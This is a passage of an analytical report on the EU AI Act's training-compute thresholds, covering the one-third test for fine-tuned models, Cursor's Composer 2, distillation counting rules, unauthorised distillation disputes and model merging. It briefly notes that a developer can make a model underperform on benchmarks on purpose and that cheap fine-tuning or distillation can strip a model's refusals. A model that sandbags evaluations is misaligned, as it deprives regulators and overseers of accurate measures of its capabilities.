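Erben and colleagues argue that training compute is the best measure currently available. A developer can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a compute threshold mainly affects companies with a lot of money. Compute is also related to performance, since across 231 language models, those trained with more of it were generally better at predicting the next word.

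Compute is a poor predictor of how well a model will do at any particular task, and later training can add a great deal of ability with very little computation. In one experiment the study describes, further training on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% as much compute as the original training. An increase that small will rarely push a model over a compute threshold. Small models improved this way still seemed less flexible across subjects than large ones, which gives some support for having a lower threshold at all.

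Neither count includes computation done when people use a model. A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by reasoning at length before it answers, or by producing many answers and picking the best. The study excludes this computation on the grounds that companies further down the supply chain decide how much to use. That argument is weak when the developer itself sells a product that reasons for several minutes by default. The omission matters less in the second tier, where the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, and more for a provider trying to work out in advance which rules will apply.

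It is unclear whether the systemic-risk threshold should be raised or lowered. Better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and the AI Office can examine only a limited number of models. The study mentions aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026. It recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year, and using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

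A higher threshold would better fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models, but it would leave the Commission to find dangerous smaller models by itself. Benchmarks would measure capabilities more directly, but nobody can run them before training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. The Commission has said it may consider benchmarks in the first tier in future.

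Neither threshold appears to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published just after the Omnibus took effect, gives 10^23 as the current figure and lists no change to either threshold among the amendments. The law firm dates the guidelines to April 2026, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presents the July 2025 text.

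## Fine-tuned models and the one-third test

The European Commission also uses training compute to decide who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act leaves this question open. Recital 97 mentions only that people can fine-tune models "into new models". On a literal reading, every fine-tuned copy in a public repository could be a new model with its own provider. The Commission avoids this result by treating the original provider differently from everyone else.

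### Changes by the original provider

A provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, even when contractors do it. This holds before and after release, however much compute the work takes. In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission had said only that different stages of development do not constitute different models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the consultation draft with the final guidelines, notes that the final text explicitly applies the compute test for modifications only to downstream companies.

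The provider therefore has only one model to document, but it must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk. Fine-tuning compute is added to the model's total, so a provider that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses 2 × 10^24 to fine-tune it has one model at 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the systemic-risk threshold.

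The rule can also postpone duties. For models released before 2 August 2025, the European Commission applies the extended deadline of August 2027 throughout the model's life. A developer that released a model in June 2025 and retrained it extensively in 2026 apparently still has until August 2027 to comply, even if the new version is far more capable.

### Changes by another party

Anyone who changes another provider's model (a *downstream modifier*) becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is the one-third test, which a modification meets if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

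Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The software firm from the recruiting example then fine-tunes the model on a large dataset of 10 billion tokens about jobs. This takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the compute needed to meet the test.

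The number of parameters is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out:

6 × P × d > (6 × P × D) / 3, which simplifies to d > D / 3

Here D is the number of tokens in the original training and d is the number in the modification. If the modifier retrains all the weights of a dense model, the test depends only on whether the modifier uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. In the example, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens.

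The Commission wanted this result because training on the same data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed threshold would have treated identical modifications differently depending on the size of the model. But the test still treats models differently depending on how much data their developers used. The annex to the guidelines includes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion. If both are general-purpose, further training on 2 trillion tokens would meet the test for the larger model, where the threshold is 1.1 trillion, but not for the smaller one, where it is 12 trillion. The Commission does not discuss this difference.

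The Commission set the threshold as high as one third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to regulators and companies further down the supply chain. It also expects the modifier to have used enough new data to justify a copyright policy and a training summary. It concedes that few modifications may currently be this large and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

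The test uses the narrow count of training compute for ordinary models and the cumulative count for models with systemic risk. If the software firm used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to update the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model and another 10^24 to generate private training data, only the 1.5 × 10^24 would count, and the firm would not meet the test. If both counted, the total of 2.5 × 10^24 would meet it.

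There is also a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a modifier adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that used 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, because the cumulative count includes the compute behind the starting weights. But the added compute is less than a third of the original compute, so the modifier does not meet the test, and the original provider's own model remains below the threshold. The same can happen with any starting model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could close the gap by treating crossing the threshold as a significant change in systemic risk, but the guidelines do not mention the case.

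### When the original figure is missing

A modifier may be unable to look up the original model's compute. In its FAQ, the European Commission includes computational resources in the documentation that providers prepare for authorities, but not in the information they must give companies that build on their models. Providers of qualifying open-source models need not prepare either document.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes one of its own thresholds. For a model with systemic risk, the test becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it becomes a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example, the true figure is about 63 times this fallback.

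| Fine-tuning data for the 70-billion-parameter model | Compute | Provider if the original compute is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP | No | No |
| 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | No | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Yes |

If the software firm fine-tunes on 100 billion tokens, it becomes a provider only because it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. It could end its duties by finding out, and the original developer could impose duties on other firms by keeping the figure secret.

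A firm in this position should try to estimate the original model's training compute. It can get the parameter count from the weights. If developers of similar models used between 10 and 20 trillion tokens, a third of the original compute is between 1.4 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That range is slightly too wide for the 30% margin that the Commission allows, but the firm's 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP is far below even the low end. It would be perverse to make the firm a provider because its estimate was imprecise.

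The fallback can also be stricter on firms that modify weaker models. When the compute used to train the original model is unknown, a firm that uses 10^23 FLOP to modify it becomes a provider if the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, but not if it was one of the most advanced.

### What the new provider owes

A firm that becomes the provider of an ordinary modified model has fairly light duties, because Recital 109 limits them to the modification. The software firm would document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data it added. If it were outside the EU, it would also need a representative there. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls this a "distributive approach", since each company is responsible for its own part.

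These parts do not always cover the whole model. The original developer may be exempt from documentation because its model is open-source. The software firm can still sell its version as a closed product and has to document only its own changes, so nobody has to document the original model for the authorities. This matters less if the firm discloses which model it started from, because anyone can examine the published weights.

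The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

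Few companies are likely to meet the one-third test when the original model took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A third of that compute is more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company that meets the test has used enough to train a model with presumed systemic risk from scratch.

Clifford Chance also observes that the Commission seems to avoid calling the result a "new model". But a provider has to place a model on the market, which means making it available for the *first* time. If the modified model were still the old one, the modifier would not have placed anything on the market and could not be its provider. The more coherent reading is that the modified model is new. The modifier then could not use the August 2027 deadline, even if the original provider still could.

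### Fine-tuning through an API

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them a copy of it. The customer uploads examples through an API, the developer's servers run the training, and the customer then sends requests to its own version. It is unclear whether the customer or the developer has modified the model. The European Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment and adds in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor.

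If the provider is whoever controls the weights, it is usually the developer, which stores them and can delete them. The customer's version is then a continuation of the developer's own model, however much training it receives. But the definition of a provider also includes anyone who "has a model developed" and markets it under its own name, which could easily describe the customer. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office later explained in an FAQ that obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. A customer that chooses the data and runs the product has some operational control even if it doesn't hold the weights.

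Even if the customer counts as the modifier, it will rarely become a provider. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens (10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each) takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. The question matters more for the developer, because if it is the modifier, its duties to update documentation and assess systemic risk extend to thousands of custom versions, trained on data that it may have promised its customers not to read.

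The developer is still the better choice for systemic risk because it can screen uploaded data, test the resulting version and shut it down. It can't do any of these after somebody has downloaded the weights. The case for choosing the developer is weaker for the training summary, because the customer knows what is in the data and the developer may not.

### A product well over the line

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, released Composer 2, a model for programming. Cursor did not at first disclose that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After this became known, Dataconomy quoted Cursor's Lee Robinson saying that only about "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base". VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* attributes the other three quarters to Cursor's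 own training.

On these figures, Cursor used three times as much compute as the base model had taken, or nine times the threshold in the one-third test. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pre-training on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks inside a copy of its own product.

Robinson's fraction is approximate, and "compute spent" might mean chip-hours or money instead of FLOP. The narrow count may also exclude the computation used to generate the model's attempts in reinforcement learning. But generating a token takes about a third as much computation as learning from it, so if the model learns from everything it generates, this exclusion reduces the count for reinforcement learning by only about a quarter. Cursor would fall below the one-third threshold only if less than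 a ninth of its training compute counted.

A rough calculation suggests that Composer 2 may also exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Digital Applied (2026) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 is a later version, so its total is probably higher. If 3 × 10^24 is a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, Composer 2's total is about 1.2 × 10^25. This estimate relies on a vendor's blog post and a rounded figure from social media, so it can't establish that Composer 2 exceeds the threshold, but it is reason enough for Cursor to do the calculation properly.

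Cursor might reply that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said the model was trained only on code and "won't be able to write poems", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). If the model is that narrow, Cursor has no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, however much compute it used. A company can thus avoid those duties by training somebody else's general-purpose model until it is no longer general-purpose.

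This argument is probably too weak for Composer 2. Sanger's description leaves out the training of Kimi K2.5, and Cursor says its own data were mostly, but not entirely, code. Besides programming, the model searches the web, answers questions, writes plans and monitors long-running jobs. The European Commission has also stated that a model can have significant generality even if its developer has made it particularly good at tasks in one domain.

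On systemic risk, it might help Cursor to argue instead that Composer 2 is not among the most advanced models. Cursor would then have to explain why its own report calls Composer 2 a "frontier-level coding model". In Cursor's internal benchmark at launch, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. But the benchmark covers only programming, so the Commission would have to decide whether matching the leading models in one field is enough to count as one of the most advanced.

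Cursor is fairly clearly the only modifier. In a post reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training and hosting platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI. Fireworks may have stored some of the weights, but Cursor designed the training and released the model under its own name, and nothing suggests that Cursor was working on Moonshot's behalf. If Composer 2 is general-purpose and available in the EU, Cursor is therefore very likely its provider.

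Composer 2.5 followed in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that it uses the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (saved copy of the weights). Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reports that Cursor's own training made up about 85% of the total compute, which would be 17 times the one-third threshold. It is unclear under the guidelines whether Composer 2 and 2.5 are one model or two. A provider's later work counts as part of the same model, but that rule starts from the provider's own large pre-training run, and in this case Moonshot did the pre-training.

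### Small changes with large effects

The one-third test handles Composer 2 well, but it cannot detect a modification that does a lot of harm with little compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) argues that a compute threshold may be insufficient for modifications that substantially change a model's behaviour and risks without extensive computation.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the operations researcher Matthias Holweg describe a company whose fine-tuning data happen to contain several news reports of misconduct at one organisation, so the model falsely accuses somebody who works there. In another of their examples, developers train a model on human feedback that overlooks psychological warning signs, and it gives harmful advice to a suicidal user. Five thousand conversations of 2,000 tokens each could be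 enough data to cause such a problem. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would again take 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

The European Commission could in principle treat a dangerous modification that used little compute as making a new provider, because its underlying standard is a significant change in the model, and compute is only an indication of one. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, also describes the threshold as a rule of thumb. However, the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small firm that relied on this would have good reason to complain if the Commission later applied the broader standard to it.

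For models with systemic risk, the original provider also covers part of the gap. The Commission makes those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider cannot foresee what they will do. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller modifications, such as fine-tuning that takes little compute and removes a model's refusals, and include them in its own risk assessment. There is no equivalent for models without systemic risk.

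### The hybrid test

Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with *consequence scanning*, in which the modifier considers whether its change introduces a new risk or amplifies an existing one. They would support this with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product can fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

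Engineers commonly score a failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Suppose the original model rarely gives dangerous advice to a suicidal user, and a reviewer scores this failure 10, 1 and 5, for a product of 50. After fine-tuning, the failure is more common and harder to notice, so the scores become 10, 3 and 8, for a product of 240. The modification has made the risk almost five times as large on this scale, but the one-third test would not detect the increase.

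The hybrid test resolves the objection only if meeting either part is enough to make the modifier a provider. If a modification had to exceed the compute threshold *and* increase risk, the test would cover even fewer cases than the Commission's current test.

Hacker and Holweg also rank the main ways of customising a model, from the lightest to the most extensive:

| Method | What the modifier does | Are the original weights changed? |
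|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Writes prompts | No |
| Hyperparameters | Adjusts settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the answers are | No |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Has the model answer from the company's own documents | No |
| Custom GPTs | Combines retrieval with detailed instructions | No |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new data or feedback | Yes, or the modifier adds a small set of new weights |
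| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one | No, the smaller model has its own |

The table is useful for understanding what engineers do, but a poor guide to risk or legal status. The four lightest methods use no training compute, so they can never meet the one-third test. Yet one of Hacker and Holweg's examples of serious harm is a retrieval system that gives factory workers outdated maintenance instructions. That fault is in the system, not the model, so the rules for systems are the natural place to deal with it. The fine-tuning row is also very broad, covering both a job of 10 million tokens and Composer 2, whose training probably took over a million times as much compute.

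The main drawback of the hybrid test is the work it requires. A firm can check the one-third test in a few minutes if it knows the original compute. Under the hybrid test, every firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model would have to analyse the risks just to find out whether it is a provider. Two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether a likelihood is 2 or 3, and the firm choosing the score has an interest in the lower one. Hacker and Holweg suggest simplified compliance options for small companies, which would reduce the work but wouldn't resolve disagreements over scores.

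Their proposals for testing are more persuasive. The original provider would test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test its version in the setting where people will use it. If somebody keeps a copy of the base model, the modifier can also ask both versions the same questions and attribute new failures to its own changes. This would make risk assessment much less dependent on anyone's scores. The comparison is easy with open weights, but a customer that fine-tunes through an API can make it only while the developer keeps the old version available.

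Hacker and Holweg also want the AI Act to match the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the Directive. They argue that under the Directive, a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer and may have to compensate people harmed by defects. Aligning the two laws would make things simpler for companies, but aligning them on compute alone would be a mistake. If a firm's fine-tuning used little compute but caused an injury, the firm would not count as the manufacturer of the modified model, and the victim might have to pursue the original developer, whose model had worked properly.

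## Distilled models

A regulator can tell which model somebody fine-tuned because the new model contains the original's weights, but a distilled model may contain none of its teacher's weights. The Commission's guidelines therefore need rules on how much of the teacher's computation to count as the student's, and these rules have some odd results.

### Text and probabilities

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student on the resulting pairs, as *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time, as it would with human-written text. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so any model with a public API can serve as the teacher.

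A developer with more access can train the student on the teacher's *output probabilities* instead. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7% and "Melbourne" 2%. Training on text would give the student only "Canberra", while training on the probabilities also teaches it that Sydney is a much more plausible answer than Toronto. The student gets this kind of extra information at every token. The method requires the teacher's weights or an API that returns probabilities, so it mainly suits laboratories that distil their own models and anyone with an open-weight teacher.

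### Why a small student can be so capable

Much of the text on the web is repetitive, wrong or irrelevant. A teacher model can write clear worked solutions to the problems the developer cares about, and the developer can discard the bad ones, so the student learns more from each token. The student's own training compute does not include the large training run that made the teacher good enough to write these solutions.

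*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates of how much compute distillation saves. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training compute. In another, researchers distilled MiniMA from Meta's Llama 2 7B with 50 times less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that distillation can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten.

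The factor of ten is a rough guess, based partly on student models that were up to ten times smaller than their teachers. A smaller model counts as a compute saving here only if it performs equally well. Most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used models that are tiny by current standards.

Newer evidence is less direct. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI is behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, even a developer that can train a model of that size still benefits from having a teacher model to distill from.

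Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can preserve selected skills in a cheaper model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A distilled model with only a few of its teacher's skills may therefore be too narrow to count legally as general-purpose.

### What the annex counts

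The annex to the European Commission's guidelines specifies what to include in the narrow count, which is used for the 10^23 criterion, and in the cumulative count, which is used for the 10^25 threshold.

| Computation | In the narrow count? | In the cumulative count? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on the teacher's text | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training text | No | Yes, including text the developer discards |
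| Generating text that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Failed experiments in generating text | No | No |
| Training the teacher | No | No |

If the teacher model generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten. All of the synthetic data counts even if the developer keeps only 1% of it. If the experiment fails and the developer discards everything, none of it counts.

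The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for a developer that collects text from the web and can't tell which pages are machine-generated, but much less sense for the developer that generated the text. Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^25 FLOP, and a student model with 100 billion parameters trains on them, which takes another 3 × 10^24. If the text stays private, the student's total is 1.3 × 10^25, and the law presumes systemic risk. If the developer publishes the text, the total falls to 3 × 10^24 and the presumption disappears, although the student is the same. The main deterrent to publishing is that competitors could also train on the text.

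Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable text, public or private, toward training compute. They compare generating it to compiling a dataset, since the text is just as useful for training other models. They acknowledge that this is in tension with recital 111 of the Act, which includes synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the recital.

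The Commission's rule is harder to apply when the teacher model belongs to someone else. A developer that buys answers through an API apparently has to count the computation done on another company's servers, even though it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed. For a private dataset made the same way, estimating the computation to within the Commission's 30% margin would be nearly impossible.

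### A worked example

A teacher model with 100 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens of private text. Generating it takes two operations per parameter per token, since the teacher only makes predictions. A developer then trains an 8-billion-parameter student from scratch on this text, which takes the usual six operations per parameter per token.

| | Calculation | Narrow count | Cumulative count |
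|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the text | 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 | Excluded | 2 × 10^23 |
| Training the student | 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^12 | 4.8 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Total | | 4.8 × 10^22 | About 2.5 × 10^23 |

The student model is under both thresholds. Its narrow count is less than half of what the general-purpose criterion requires, and its cumulative count is one-fortieth of the systemic-risk threshold.

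The student model may still be general-purpose under the Commission's exception for models that miss the criterion but have enough generality. If the prompts covered everything from translation to programming, the case for applying the exception is strong. The student has 8 billion parameters, eight times the number mentioned in recital 98, and it learned by predicting the next token in a large amount of text. If distillation saved 60% of the compute, a model trained without it would have needed 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to match the student, which is enough to meet the criterion.

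If the prompts were all about maritime insurance, the student would probably be too narrow, even with identical compute, so the developer has to test what its student can do. Such cases could be quite common among distilled models, though the Commission presumably expected them to be rare.

The narrow count itself is uncertain if the developer trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. The teacher must process each of the trillion tokens, which again takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues classify this computation as directly contributing to updates of the student's weights, because the probabilities are part of the training signal. If the Commission agreed, the student's narrow count would be about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the student would meet the criterion.

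This classification is debatable. A developer can store a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text and reuse them to train a second student, much as it could reuse the text. The case for counting the teacher's output is stronger when the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, because those scores fit only that student at that stage of its training. The Commission does not distinguish between these methods, so the developer has to decide.

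### The laboratory's student and the outsider's

Suppose the same teacher was trained on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed to have systemic risk. Its developer sells the 8-billion-parameter student as a cheaper version. On one reading, the student belongs to the teacher's lifecycle, as does a provider's other later work on its model. The developer would then have to cover the student in its systemic-risk assessment, even though the student took only 0.4% as much compute to train.

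On the other reading, the student is a new model. A model's lifecycle starts with a large pre-training run, which the European Commission describes as a foundational run on a large amount of data to build general capabilities. Training a fresh set of weights on a trillion tokens fits that description well. The annex doesn't settle which reading is right, because it excludes the training of a parent model "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

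The first reading fits better with the Commission's stated wish to interpret "model" broadly. It is also less burdensome than it sounds, because the measures only have to be proportionate to the risk, and a student model this small may add little to the risk the teacher already poses.

If an outsider makes an identical student by buying the text through an API, the student cannot be part of the teacher's lifecycle unless the outsider is working on the laboratory's behalf. Treating the outsider as a downstream modifier would be a mistake because it would leave no one responsible for the student. The outsider would not become a provider, because the threshold is one third of the teacher's compute, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 16 times the student's cumulative count. The laboratory would not be responsible either, and might not know that the student existed.

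The outsider is better seen as the provider of a new model than as a modifier of the teacher, because the teacher's weights are unchanged. If the student is general-purpose, the outsider's duties would cover the whole student. The same student weights could therefore come with systemic-risk duties when the laboratory releases them, but only the ordinary duties, or none, when an outsider does.

Many outsiders start from an existing model. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The researchers modified Qwen, not o1, so the one-third test compares their compute with that of Qwen's original training. At 2,000 tokens per example, they would have used about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, far less than a third of what it takes to train a model of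 that size.

**The unreleased teacher.** Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could train a teacher above the systemic-risk threshold, never release it, and sell only a student below the threshold. They wrote this before the guidelines came out, but a developer could still do it because the teacher's training is excluded from the count. The lifecycle rule would prevent this if the student counts as the same model as its teacher. Even then, the AI Office would have to find out that the teacher exists.

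They suggest two remedies. The first would apply the extra duties to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold. This is simple, but it would treat an 8-billion-parameter student like one of the most advanced models. The second would lower the EU threshold for distilled models to 10^24 FLOP, to reflect a tenfold saving in compute. However, the studies they cite imply savings ranging from 2.5-fold to 50-fold, so a single adjustment would be too strict for some students and too lenient for others. New York's legislators instead wrote distillation into their definition of a frontier model.

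### DLA Piper's reading

A post on Technology's Legal Edge, the law firm DLA Piper's blog, interprets the counting rules very differently. It advises that a distilled or quantised version of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". On this view, a small version is general-purpose whenever the large one was. The teacher's 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would count towards the total for the student in the example, which would easily meet the criterion.

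For a student trained from scratch, this contradicts the annex. The European Commission lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the things a provider need not include in the wider of the two counts. The narrow count is even less likely to include it, because training the teacher never updated the student's weights.

DLA Piper's argument is more convincing for quantisation. A quantised model has the original's weights at lower precision, so the original training produced them. The same may be true of a student that a developer makes by removing parts of the teacher and then using distillation to recover what was lost. The annex counts the compute used to train any existing weights that a model incorporates, but excludes the compute used to train a parent model. Both rules apply here, because the teacher is the student's parent model and also the source of its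 weights. Counting the compute seems right, since the student contains the results of that training.

DLA Piper's conclusion could also be correct for a laboratory's own student model, but because of the lifecycle rule rather than the compute. A company that followed the firm's advice would at worst prepare documentation it didn't need. An outsider that relied on the annex alone, and overlooked the exception for capable models below the criterion, would take a bigger risk.

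### Distillation without permission

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission, but not to distillation itself, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models.

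A campaign of this size would hardly affect the Commission's counts. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or 1.6% of the text in the worked example. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters could generate them with about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Such data is valuable because of the quality of the answers, which a compute threshold does not measure.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter seen by Reuters. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory, while Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of that month. Moonshot also made Kimi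 K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2. Even if some of Kimi's training data came from an American model, the cost of training that model would not count towards Kimi or Composer.

The replies have mostly defended distillation. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian says distillation is a common way of compressing models and calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". These replies don't address the fraudulent accounts, which are the more serious part of Anthropic's complaint. Alibaba had not responded when the article came out.

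It is also unclear how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. AsiaOne quotes an American official who considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the developers' operations disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms and data. EconoTimes notes that the published figures don't settle the question.

Distillation itself is not illegal, so the accusers have had to rely on other areas of law.

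Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's prohibit training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also accused the three laboratories of evading its regional restrictions. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a laboratory that buys transcripts of other people's conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the terms. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

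**Trade secrets and copyright.** At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials warned their Chinese counterparts that collecting a model's outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. "Intellectual-property theft" could refer to either trade secrets or copyright. Copyright is the weaker basis in the United States, where protection requires a human author and a model's answers usually have none. Trade-secret law is more promising, because it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening fake accounts involves misrepresentation. However, it permits reverse engineering, and a company that sells answers to millions of customers will struggle to show that they are secret. The model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify as a secret.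 According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic says that distillers were trying to obtain this reasoning.

**Export control.** The United States could put the accused companies on its Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence before supplying them. Zhou reports that by mid-October it had not listed them for distillation. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule makes it harder to train a student model but does not regulate the use of a teacher model's answers.

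Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urges Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to use the Entity List. Hansen describes distillation as using false accounts. This confuses a training method with one dishonest way of getting the data, and as a legal definition it would miss a laboratory that buys transcripts. Anthropic's distinction based on permission is more useful, because the training can be identical with or without permission.

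Anthropic argues that distilling a model without permission is unsafe because the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. That is plausible, since a developer can remove the teacher's refusals from the training data. But the AI Act requires only providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate such dangers, and a student can easily fall below the compute threshold for that category. The duties would then apply only if the Commission designated the student as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities or impact.

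A company that trains a general-purpose student model on a teacher model's answers and releases the student in the EU is the provider responsible for that model under the Act, whether it licensed the answers or obtained them improperly. It must also publish a summary of the student's training content, and an honest summary could give the teacher's developer useful evidence for a lawsuit.

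## Merged models

A merged model is made entirely from its parents' weights, unlike a student model trained from scratch. Merging takes almost no computation, so anyone with an ordinary computer can publish a model that incorporates two very expensive training runs. The Commission's guidelines count the compute from both runs toward the merged model's total, but they don't make clear who is responsible for the merged model.

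### How merging works

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey methods that range from plain averaging to evolutionary search. An average can also favour one model over the other. For two models with the same architecture, each weight of the merged model is

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

If a weight is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, and w₁ is 0.75, the merged weight is 0.3. Merging repeats this calculation for every weight.

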